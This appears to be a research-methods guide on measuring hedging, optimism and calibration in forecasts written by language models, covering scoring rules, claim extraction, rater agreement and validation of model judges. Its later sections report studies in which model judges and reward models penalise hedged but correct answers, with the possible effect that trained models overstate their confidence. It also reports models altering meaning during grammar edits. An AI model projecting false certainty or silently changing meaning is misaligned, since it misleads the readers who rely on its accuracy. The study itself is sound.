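# Measuring hedging, epistemic markers and optimism in forecasts written by language models

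## What hedging, commitment, optimism and miscalibration mean

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People ask these models about the future, such as whether a bill will pass, how fast prices will rise, or what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do in 2030. The answers are often prose full of words like "could", "likely" and "uncertain", and many end optimistically. Judging such answers draws on linguistics, which studies how writers signal doubt, and on the theory of forecasting, which scores stated probabilities against what later happened.

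Suppose a model answers that AI could transform drug discovery over the next decade, that significant uncertainty remains, but that with careful oversight patients are likely to benefit. One reader finds this evasive and another finds it rosy. Both may be right about the tone without having found a mistake, because doubt is appropriate when nobody can yet answer the question, and a cheerful forecast is accurate if things do go well. A reader can identify hedging from the text alone, but judging whether there is too much of it requires comparing forecasts with what happens, usually across many forecasts.

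A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "might". The text-implied probability of a claim is the probability that a reader, or a fixed rule for converting words into numbers, assigns to it from the wording alone. Commitment is how far a prediction rules out outcomes and lets a stranger check it after a stated date. Optimism is a tendency to rate welcome outcomes as more probable, or unwelcome ones as less probable, than the evidence supports. These properties can vary independently. "Patients will certainly benefit in time" contains no hedge and implies a high probability, but it commits the writer to almost nothing because it names no date and no measure of benefit. "There is perhaps a 20% chance that regulators approve an AI-designed drug before 2029" is hedged and implies a low probability, but anyone can check in 2029 whether the approval came.

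### Four things that can disagree

Every forecast involves an outcome, the model's internal confidence, the wording, and the belief a reader forms. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of how widely these can differ. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but the model answers C and assigns that answer a probability of 0.46. A person who reads the model's explanation puts the probability that C is right at 0.95.

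Internal confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is, based on something other than its wording. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues estimate it from token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes asking the model the same question many times and subtracting from one the share of answers that contradict the answer being tested. If four of ten samples contradict it, internal confidence is 0.6.

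Forecasts complicate the sampling method. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% in all ten samples, the method gives that statement a confidence of 1.0 because the samples agree, even though the forecast probability of rain is only 60%. Anyone who samples forecasts first has to decide whether to measure the model's confidence in the event or in the stated probability.

Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability a reader would give it based on its wording alone. They measure it with a model judge, a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human rater. They define the faithfulness of a response as one minus the average distance between decisiveness and internal confidence. An answer with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 therefore scores 0.7. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the measure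 that weights every level of confidence equally, and on which wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5.

Real readers respond to more than expressions of doubt. In experiments with 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the stated certainty of an explanation ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and its length. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also interpret the same word differently. Some take "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others one near fifty per cent, according to earlier research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A text-implied probability is thus an average or a convention, and a particular reader may infer a different one.

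The literature uses "miscalibrated" for gaps between more than one pair of these quantities. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) first defines epistemic calibration as a match between a model's internal confidence and its language, and a few pages later as a match between its language and its correctness. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) calls a model's texts linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the probabilities that reader forms with their help are calibrated. By this definition, the same text can be calibrated for one reader but not for another.

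| Gap between | What a gap means | Term in use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence and outcomes | The model is wrong about its own reliability | Miscalibration of the model |
| Wording and internal confidence | The text overstates or understates how sure the model is | Lack of faithfulness (Yona and colleagues); epistemic miscalibration (Ghafouri and colleagues) |
| Wording and outcomes | Claims worded as likely come true too seldom or too often | Epistemic miscalibration again (Ghafouri and colleagues) |
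| Reader's belief and outcomes | The reader ends up with poor probabilities | Linguistic miscalibration (*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*) |
| Reader's belief and internal confidence | Something gets lost between model and reader | Calibration gap (Steyvers and colleagues) |

Making a model's wording match its internal confidence can widen the gap between wording and outcomes. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 in a class of predictions, of which 70% come true. Writing "almost certainly" would express that confidence faithfully but mislead readers, who would be better served by "probably" if they take it to mean 70%, even though it understates the model's confidence. The gap between wording and outcomes matters most for judging forecasts. Comparing internal confidence with the wording and with outcomes helps to locate the cause of that gap, which may be what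 the model has learned or only how it writes.

### Hedges, boosters and sources

The study of hedges began with category membership and only later turned to doubt. *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) starts from experiments in which people ranked robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins. If membership in a category comes in degrees, so does the truth of a sentence that asserts it. Hedges are words that change this degree of truth, or words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". On Lakoff's own rough figures, an American man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall to degree 0.8 but very tall only to degree 0.5. Similarly, "a chicken is sort of a bird" is true or close to true, but "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is unquestionably a bird. Lakoff's list of hedges includes "very" and "really" alongside "sort of" and "roughly",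 though later authors put these two pairs in opposite classes.

Later linguists extended the idea of hedging from parts of a sentence to the speaker's attitude towards the whole sentence. Viadrina University's introduction to the field, *Hedging*, traces this change in detail. The most useful division for forecasts comes from *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982), a study of doctors talking to one another in a children's intensive-care unit. It distinguishes approximators, which hedge the content of a claim, from shields, which hedge the speaker's commitment to it. In "His feet were sort of blue", "sort of" is an approximator because it changes which colours would make the sentence true. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a shield because the doctor vouches less for the claim about the feet without changing it.

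The two kinds of hedge affect a forecast differently. "Roughly 40% of firms will use AI agents by 2028" is harder to check than the same sentence without "roughly", because it leaves open whether 34% would count. "I think 40% of firms will use AI agents by 2028" sounds less certain than the sentence without "I think", but is just as easy to check. A count that combines both kinds of hedge therefore mixes a loss of commitment with a fall in text-implied probability.

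The boundary is not always firm. Viadrina reports and agrees with the objection that the division works only in the abstract and describes sentences better than language in use. In forecasts, the word "could" is hard to classify. "AI could replace most translators by 2030" may mean that the technology will be capable of it, or that the writer sees some chance of it happening. A person may be nearly certain that the technology will be capable of replacing them but think it improbable that it will do so.

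*Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005), which is based on 240 research articles and interviews with academics, describes hedges such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps" as withholding full commitment to a proposition, and boosters such as "clearly" and "obviously" as expressing certainty. Both are epistemic markers, a wider class that includes any expression of how sure the writer is or how the writer knows. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) draws on several strands of linguistics for a typology of these markers. It broadly divides them into weakeners and strengtheners, and markers of source can be either.

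| Marker | Direction | What it does | Example in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximator | Weakener | Loosens the content of the claim | "about half of all firms" |
| Plausibility shield | Weakener | Lowers the speaker's commitment | "I believe prices will fall" |
| Booster | Strengthener | Asserts certainty | "prices will undoubtedly fall" |
| Factive verb | Strengthener | Takes the truth of the claim for granted | "we know that prices will fall" |
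| Evidential marker | Either | Indicates where the information comes from | "according to the central bank, prices will fall" |

Two further features cut across these classes: whether the writer names a source, and whether the first person appears.

The finer classes of marker affect how models behave. Zhou and colleagues inserted fifty markers into trivia questions, so that a prompt ended in "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let models complete the answer. With the largest original GPT-3 model, accuracy averaged 47% after weakeners and 40% after strengtheners. Factive verbs accounted for the difference. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" lowered accuracy to 14%, while many other phrasings gave perfect scores. These results are a reason to record the type of each marker instead of a single total. They don't show how reliable a hedge in a current model's answer is,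 because the markers were in the question and the models are now several generations old.

Attributions need particular care in forecasts, which often open with phrases like "many experts expect". Readers can look up a named source, but they cannot check the authority that an unnamed one lends a claim. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) explains that the organisers of a 2010 competition in detecting uncertain sentences treated vague attribution as a form of uncertainty, so a sentence beginning "Some people claim" counted as uncertain. Choi and colleagues applied the same rules to writing about genetically modified crops, and their two annotators disagreed over whether "more than threefold" made a sentence about cassava production uncertain. Cases like this help explain Viadrina's view that no clear-cut list of hedges is possible, because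 words become hedges through their context.

### Why a hedge need not report doubt

Writers hedge for several reasons, some of which have little to do with probability. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, distinguishes three functions of hedges in academic prose. They can state accurately how much is known, as when a biologist writes that X "may cause" Y. They can protect the writer's reputation if the claim turns out to be false. They can also show respect to readers by leaving them room to disagree. A single "may" can serve all three functions at once, and Hyland warns that it is often impossible to identify one motive for a given example.

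A peer tutor who knows the answer may still hedge to soften a correction. *When to generate hedges in peer-tutoring interactions* (Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell, 2023) cites an earlier finding that confident tutors hedge more when they have little rapport with the pupil, and that their pupils then attempt and solve more problems. A disputed example from science is Watson and Crick's announcement of the structure of DNA, which opens with "We wish to suggest a structure". Choi and colleagues note that scholars still argue over whether Watson and Crick meant to be modest.

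Writers can also sound more certain than they are. A sociologist Hyland interviewed described building "a façade of authority" in print and wanting to stand behind a claim even when uncertain of it. Convention also affects how often writers hedge. In Hyland's corpus of 56 research articles, hedges averaged 14.6 per 1,000 words, with 20.0 in marketing and 9.6 in physics. Some of that difference reflects firmer evidence in physics, but some reflects what readers in each field expect, and a raw count cannot separate the two.

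Language models learned to write from text by people with all these motives. In a popular training dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty on question-and-answer websites tend to accompany answers, while expressions of certainty tend to accompany questions. They suggest that models may reproduce such patterns regardless of how sure they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how models put uncertainty into words, argues that most research on language technology overlooks these nuances of human communication. A hedge in a model's forecast is therefore evidence of the model's style, but whether it also indicates doubt needs to be tested.

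### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Once a forecast has a probability, whether the model stated it or a rater inferred it from the wording, standard scores can compare it with what happened. The most basic idea is calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days and it rains on seven of them, the forecasts are calibrated. Overconfident forecasts are too far from 50% for the frequencies observed, as they would be if it rained on only five of those days, and underconfident forecasts are too close to 50%, as they would be if it rained on nine. The same definitions apply below 50%, so a forecaster who gives 10% to events that happen 30% of the time is overconfident that they will not happen.

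The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so two such forecasts, one for an event that happens and one for an event that doesn't, average 0.34. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The score can be calculated for a single forecast, without grouping forecasts into bins, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell probable events from improbable ones.

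Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the first of these. It sorts answers or forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that proved correct, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ N) × |average confidence − share correct|

ECE has no sign, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, so a report of it also needs to state the direction of the error. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 0.9, of which seven come true, and ten at 0.6, of which eight come true. The forecaster is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and each bin is off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. If only four of the predictions at 0.6 had come true, the forecaster would be overconfident in both bins, but the ECE would still be 0.2.

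AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly drawn correct answer above a randomly drawn wrong one. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties usually count as half, so a signal that never varies scores 0.5, the level of chance. For forecasts of events, AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly drawn event that happened above one that did not.

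Steyvers and colleagues used this score to show how much information fails to reach the reader. They tested three models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a probability of 40%, which is the base rate, or overall frequency. Another gives 70% to fifty events, of which 35 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 happen. A third has the same knowledge as the second but halves each of the second's probabilities.

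| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| States 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| States 35% or 5% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The base-rate forecaster and the informed one have the same ECE. Halving every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged, so the forecaster who does this has the same AUROC as the informed one. The Brier score is different for all three, but it doesn't show what went wrong in each case.

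A model that attaches the same "may" to every prediction is like a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Yona and colleagues observe that such hedging can match the overall error rate without indicating which answers are more likely to be wrong. Good calibration also does not make up for a poor ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in the literature on factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

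None of these scores measures optimism, because they are calculated the same way for welcome and unwelcome events. A forecaster who gives 50% to welcome events that happen 30% of the time is optimistic, and also underconfident because 50% is too close to the middle. If the events were unwelcome instead, the forecaster would be pessimistic, but the ECE and the Brier score would be the same. To tell optimism from pessimism, someone has to label each event as welcome or unwelcome, preferably before anyone knows the outcome.

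## Collecting the forecasts and setting up the raters

Suppose a researcher asks a model for essays about life with AI in 2040, compares them with central-bank inflation forecasts, and finds twice as many hedges in the essays. The model may hedge more than economists do, but the gap may equally come from the essay form, the distant date or the subject. To rule out those explanations, the researcher has to choose the texts carefully before counting the hedges.

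### Choosing what to ask

A single question, such as "Will German unemployment exceed 7% in December 2027?", usually produces a short answer with one main prediction, which is easy to score later. An essay prompt, such as "How will AI change work by 2035?", lets the model choose what to predict, how vaguely, and how to end. Essays are therefore better for studying ordinary prose and hopeful endings, but two models may write about different events. With a scenario prompt, the model writes a story about the future. Story writers state events flatly ("In March 2029 the firm dismisses its last programmer") even when they think the whole story improbable, so a lack of hedges in a scenario is a convention of the form, not a sign of confidence. Narrative prompts can also change the forecasts themselves, which is another reason to analyse scenarios separately.

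The choice of material can determine the result. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) studied forward-looking claims in 50 filings that companies made before selling shares to the public. They chose filings that contained letters from founders or chief executives, and warn that this may over-represent aspirational language. Asking a model for its "vision" of the future would have a similar effect.

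A study that will later test calibration also needs forecasts that come due soon and that the model made before the outcome was known. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used 150 forecasts on 15 topics, which a model generated in February 2024 and the researchers checked in October 2024. Generating the forecasts first keeps the answers out of the model's training data. The forecasts are still not independent, because a single event such as a recession can settle several on the same topic.

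Researchers next choose whether to ask the model to express uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses paired prompts. Both ask for an answer of at most one sentence, and the second also tells the model to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging". Unprompted answers show how the model hedges by default, which is what ordinary users see, while prompted answers show what it can do when asked. Because the second prompt requests hedges, their number means little by itself, but a researcher can still test whether they fall on the right claims. If the study also needs a numerical probability, requesting it in a separate conversation is safer, because a model that has just written "35%" may word its prose to match.

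### How many samples to take

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so one answer per question confuses the model's habits with chance. But ten answers to one question resemble each other and carry less information than answers to ten questions. With Q questions and m answers to each, the standard error of an average, such as average hedge density (hedges per 100 words), is

standard error = √( variance between questions ÷ Q + variance within questions ÷ (Q × m) )

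Suppose hedge density has a standard deviation of 1 between questions, and also of 1 between answers to the same question. Fifty questions with one answer each give a standard error of the mean of 0.20. Collecting ten answers to each of the fifty lowers it only to 0.15, while 500 questions with one answer each lower it to 0.06. With 500 answers to collect, it is therefore mostly better to add new questions, with a few repeats to show how stable the answers are. Estimating internal confidence from repeated samples needs more repeats, but a subset of the questions may be enough.

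### Finding human texts to compare

Testing a claim that models hedge more than people, or sound more hopeful, requires human forecasts for comparison. Good texts for this comparison answer the same questions as the model's forecasts, at about the same length and for the same readers, and are written without help from a model. Checking whether events a model calls "likely" happen 70% of the time requires only the model's forecasts and the outcomes.

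The last condition is now hard to meet. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. The study gave three models the same drafts and feedback. The models changed the meaning much more than the students did, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The grammar edit deleted "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. Even a light edit can therefore change the hedging and optimism that a study of forecasts sets out to measure.

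Published forecasts by experts may have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, covers the subject that researchers studying AI forecasts would want, but its methods chapter states that the prose was "primarily machine-generated", under human direction and review. It also reports that the models' drafts sometimes overstated the confidence of the sources. Few publications disclose this much, so a byline does not prove that a person chose the hedges.

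Texts from before late 2022 avoid the problem, but their writers had less evidence about language models than the training data of a 2026 model contains, and may have hedged more about them for that reason. Old texts therefore suit topics on which the evidence has changed little. For the future of AI, it is cleaner to pay people to answer the same questions now, under supervision and without a model, as the 45 people in the control group of a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues did.

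Text that people and a model write together doesn't provide this comparison, because it doesn't show how the model would write alone. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote scenarios about science funding and satellite cybersecurity while a model offered suggestions. The participants' own writing contained more amplifiers, such as "very" and "extremely", and expressed more nervousness than the suggestions they accepted. But they accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, and they supplied the feelings in the scenarios while the model supplied the structure and physical detail. The gap in amplifiers may reflect this division of labour.

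### Holding length, genre and topic fixed

Length distorts any measure of whether a text contains a hedge. If each sentence has a 30% chance of containing one, independently of the others, 30% of one-sentence answers will contain a hedge, but so will 83% of five-sentence answers. Dividing the number of hedges by the number of words solves this problem, but standard disclaimers then raise the rate more in short texts. A disclaimer with three hedges adds 3 hedges per 100 words to a 100-word answer and only 0.3 to a 1,000-word essay. Researchers can request a narrow range of lengths, compare only texts within it, and report results with and without disclaimers.

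Automated scoring is sensitive to length too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. They lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 and measured how often each reward model still ranked them above wrong ones. An older reward model favoured the long solutions, while several newer ones penalised them, so a single correction for length would not suit every scorer.

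Conventions of hedging differ between genres, as they do between Hyland's academic fields. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which job candidates used about 2.0 to 2.2 hedges per 100 words, more than the average in Hyland's research articles. Researchers should therefore compare essays with essays, and chat answers with chat answers.

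If people and a model write about different topics, their overall hedging rates can differ even when they hedge equally on each topic. Suppose both use 3 hedges per 100 words when writing about AI and 1 when writing about elections. If 80% of the model's words are about AI but only 20% of the people's are, the model averages 2.6 and the people 1.4. Giving both the same questions avoids this problem. Where that is impossible, a researcher can calculate the difference within each topic and then average the differences.

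### Dividing the text into claims

Hedge density can be calculated for a whole text, but probabilities and outcomes belong to individual claims. The following constructed passage, of 37 words, will serve as the example for the measurements in later sections:

> AI systems could automate much of software engineering by 2030, though considerable uncertainty remains. Job losses are likely in some regions. It is possible that a serious accident will occur. With thoughtful governance, humanity will probably flourish.

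It contains four predictions and one disclaimer. Words in brackets are the rater's inference from context.

| Unit | Type | What the raters have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems could automate much of software engineering by 2030 | Prediction | Whether "could" refers to ability or to chance |
| considerable uncertainty remains | Disclaimer | Whether it covers this claim or the whole passage |
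| Job losses [from AI] are likely in some regions | Prediction | Whether "by 2030" carries over from the first sentence |
| It is possible that a serious accident [involving AI] will occur | Prediction | Whether "by 2030" carries over |
| With thoughtful governance, humanity will probably flourish | Conditional prediction | Whether it is really advice to govern thoughtfully |

The passage contains no background or explicit advice. "Many firms already use AI to write code" would be background, because it describes the present and someone can check it today. "Governments should pay for retraining" would be advice. Raters label both kinds of statement and leave them out of the calculations on predictions because, although they may contain hedges, they can't come true as a forecast can.

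Ready-made tools for dividing text come mostly from fact-checking, and they can discard sentences that a study of forecasts needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, which splits an answer into sentences, selects those with verifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording or drops the sentence, and breaks what remains into claims. In their examples, the selection step rejects a sentence on regenerative medicine because "could" makes it speculative. It also cuts the warning that some organisms "may not survive much longer" from a sentence about threats to them, and keeps the rest. Their human raters worked from a similar rule, which listed "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation. This rule suits fact-checking, but it could remove most or all of the predictions in the sample passage. A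 study of forecasts can keep the other steps and change the selection rule to retain every statement about what will or may happen after the date of writing.

*LoGU* (2024) comes closer to what is needed. It breaks long answers into single claims and sorts them by whether outside knowledge supports them, outside knowledge refutes them, or they express uncertainty. For forecasts, though, hedging works better as a separate label, recorded alongside whether the prediction came true, because hedged predictions also turn out true or false.

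How finely to divide a forecast into claims is partly a matter of convention. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, faithful to the original, verifiable and understandable without its context. A study of forecasts cannot require verifiability, because how far a forecast can be checked is one of the things it measures. Indivisibility is also hard to apply, as Metropolitansky and Larson point out: a sentence about plastic-bag bans in California and New York splits into one claim for each state, but could be split further until it reaches "California exists". A workable rule for forecasts is to split a sentence where its parts could come true separately, and to copy any hedge that covers both parts into each. Conditions have to stay attached, because without its opening phrase the last sentence of the passage would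 predict that humanity will flourish however it governs AI.

Missing context causes a similar problem. Taken alone, "a serious accident will occur" is almost certain to come true, because serious accidents happen every day. Metropolitansky and Larson propose that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, as it clearly could here. They put inferred words in brackets, as in the table above, so readers can see what the rater added.

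Models find claims much less reliably than they label them. Kannan and colleagues had three people mark the claims in each filing and kept the 5,066 passages that at least two had marked. The best of the ten models they tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, found 66% of these claims, but only 17% of what it extracted matched one. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 27.6 out of 100. When given the claims, the models assigned them to the correct subject, out of five, 57% to 77% of the time. Most filings ran to more than 128,000 tokens, so a model should do better on a one-page forecast.

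Nine of the ten models also missed claims about organisation and culture more often than any other kind. If a model extracting forecasts missed vague or gloomy predictions more often than others, the remaining sample would look more committed or more cheerful than the text. A person should therefore check the list of claims before the raters use it. All raters should work from the same list, because otherwise a disagreement about where a claim ends will look like a disagreement about hedging.

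### Writing the guide and rating twice

A coding guide is a written set of rules for what raters should label, in what units, and how they should decide doubtful cases. For the sample passage, it would state whether "could" always counts as a hedge, whether "some regions" counts as one, and whether a date in one sentence also applies to the next. It should also list what raters should ignore. *Ebisu* (2026), a set of tests of language models on Japanese finance, includes rules for rating how firmly company representatives commit themselves when answering questions. Raters judge the strength of the commitment, not whether the statement is correct. Hedges lower the rating, but tone, length and politeness do not affect it, and conventional polite phrases do not count as commitments. Its rule of giving each answer a single label for overall stance would not suit forecasts, because in the sample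 passage one label would cover both a dated claim about software and an undated one about human flourishing.

Two people should then label the same claims independently, without knowing which texts came from a model or which predictions came true. Hiding the source works only partly, because the language can reveal it. In *The As-If Machine*, a classifier using only linguistic features distinguished human text from accepted AI suggestions with an AUROC of 0.91 on one topic and 0.94 on the other. Raters may notice similar differences, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess who wrote each text and checking whether their guesses correlate with their labels.

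Practice helps raters agree. Metropolitansky and Larson's three raters labelled nine answers, discussed their disagreements, did the same with nine more, and then worked alone on the other 378, with two raters for each answer. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance and can handle more than two raters, rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then to 0.72. For the 82% of sentences in the final round where both raters marked themselves as confident, it was 0.86, so some of the disagreement came from sentences that the raters themselves found doubtful. One of the three raters was also an author of the paper and settled the disagreements in the final round, which pulls the final labels towards one person's reading. An independent third rater would avoid that.

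Cohen's kappa is the usual measure for two raters. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 sentences as follows.

| | B: hedged | B: not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| A: hedged | 75 | 5 |
| A: not hedged | 5 | 15 |

Suppose two raters label 100 sentences, agree on 90, and each mark 80% as hedged. If they labeled at random at those rates, they would both choose "hedged" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "not hedged" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if each rater marked half the sentences as hedged, and 0.44 if each marked 90%. Language-model prose often contains so many hedges that raters would agree on most sentences by chance, so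 a report should give the raw agreement, the kappa and the share of each label together.

Researchers should also report when the raters produced the labels. In one preregistered study, kappa rose from 0.498 to 1.0 after the raters reread the rules. Agreement measured before any discussion shows how well the guide works for someone who has only read it. Agreement on labels can also hide disagreement about which claims to mark. In Kannan and colleagues' study, all three raters chose the same subject for 91% of the claims that all three had marked, but that figure excludes every claim that at least one of them missed.

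### Why agreement does not make a label valid

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they follow the same bad rule. If the guide tells them to mark every "could" as a hedge, they will both mark "By 2020, computers could translate simple sentences", which reports a past ability and expresses no doubt. Kappa would be 1.0 despite the error, so a validity check needs evidence from outside the guide. One check is to ask new readers how probable the claim sounds with and without the supposed hedge. If their answers don't differ, the word was probably not weakening the claim. Another is to ask a linguist who has not seen the guide to label the hardest cases.

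### Validating a model judge

Human rating is slow, so most large studies use a model judge for some of it. A judge's labels depend heavily on its instructions. *MetaFaith* (2025) tells its judge to score assertiveness from 0 to 1 and to give 1.0 to an answer that avoids the question. A model that declined to make any forecast would therefore get the highest assertiveness score. That rule may suit the paper's original purpose, but a study of forecasts would have to count such refusals separately.

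To validate a judge, researchers need a sample of human-labelled claims that nobody used while writing the judge's prompt. The sample should include every source, genre and topic in the study. Researchers can then compare the kappa between the judge and the human raters with the kappa among the human raters. Comparing overall totals is not enough, because a judge can match the human totals while disagreeing on most individual claims. In a study by Kannan and colleagues of what had become of 1,000 claims in company filings, human raters judged 36.9% delivered and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 37.5% delivered, but none of the models tested matched the human verdict on more than 44.1% of the claims.

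A judge's error rates also need to be similar across the groups being compared. Suppose half the sentences in both the human and the model forecasts contain hedges. If a judge never flags an unhedged sentence but finds 95% of the hedged ones in the model forecasts and only 80% in the human forecasts, the measured rates will be 47.5% for the model and 40% for humans, even though the true rates are equal.

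*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses several models as judges and averages out their individual biases. It instructs them to score confidence from the wording alone, without using what they know about the facts. But averaging cannot remove a bias the judges share, and several experiments have found such a bias.

### Model judges mark hedged text down

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests for this bias. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and made versions with phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but", which did not affect whether the answers were correct. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version, and marked the answer as correct or incorrect. Among correct answers written by GPT-4, hedging cut the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share that the small model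 Llama-3-8B accepted from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo instead accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. People given the same task were right 87.3% of the time without markers and 87.0% with hedges, although this check used only 100 items per condition.

These judges are now old, but they showed this tendency even though they had the reference answer. Later experiments found the same tendency in other settings. Kharchenko and colleagues gave seven models pairs of job-interview answers with the same content, one hedged and one confident, and repeated each condition 20 times for each model. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to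 the same wrong answer with a hedge. Since reward models help to train other models, this bias could lead those models to overstate their confidence.

The most detailed evidence comes from scientific peer review. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, while the hedged versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. Six model reviewers then scored each version separately from 1 to 10.

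All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The preference was weakest in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the hedged version higher for 27%. It was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the figures were 40% and 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version. Most of the differences were at most one point. When the same model reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.48 to 1.24, depending on the model, so the bias would be hard to see in one review and shows up only across many matched pairs. Versions rewritten in the style of native and non-native English speakers got almost identical average scores, so rewriting alone did not cause the bias.

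The confident and hedged versions differed in both hedges and boosters, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also made versions that changed only the hedges or only the boosters, using word lists and fixed rules. They gave these edited versions to three of the reviewers. Each cell below shows the percentage of papers whose edited version scored higher, then the percentage whose edited version scored lower. The rest were ties.

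| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Boosters added to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered scores with all three reviewers. Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding them to hedged text lowered scores further. The bias is therefore mainly a penalty for hedging, not a reward for boosters. All six reviewers also scored the hedged rewrites below the original texts, while only two scored the confident rewrites above them.

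There are two reasons for caution. First, inserting words by rule can produce clumsy sentences, and a text that describes a claim as both "clearly" and "possibly" true may have lost marks for incoherence. Second, a reviewer might reasonably read a hedge as a sign that the authors trust their evidence less, even if the experiment kept the evidence the same. The second reason doesn't apply when the judge has a reference answer, as in the test on factual questions, but the penalty appeared there too.

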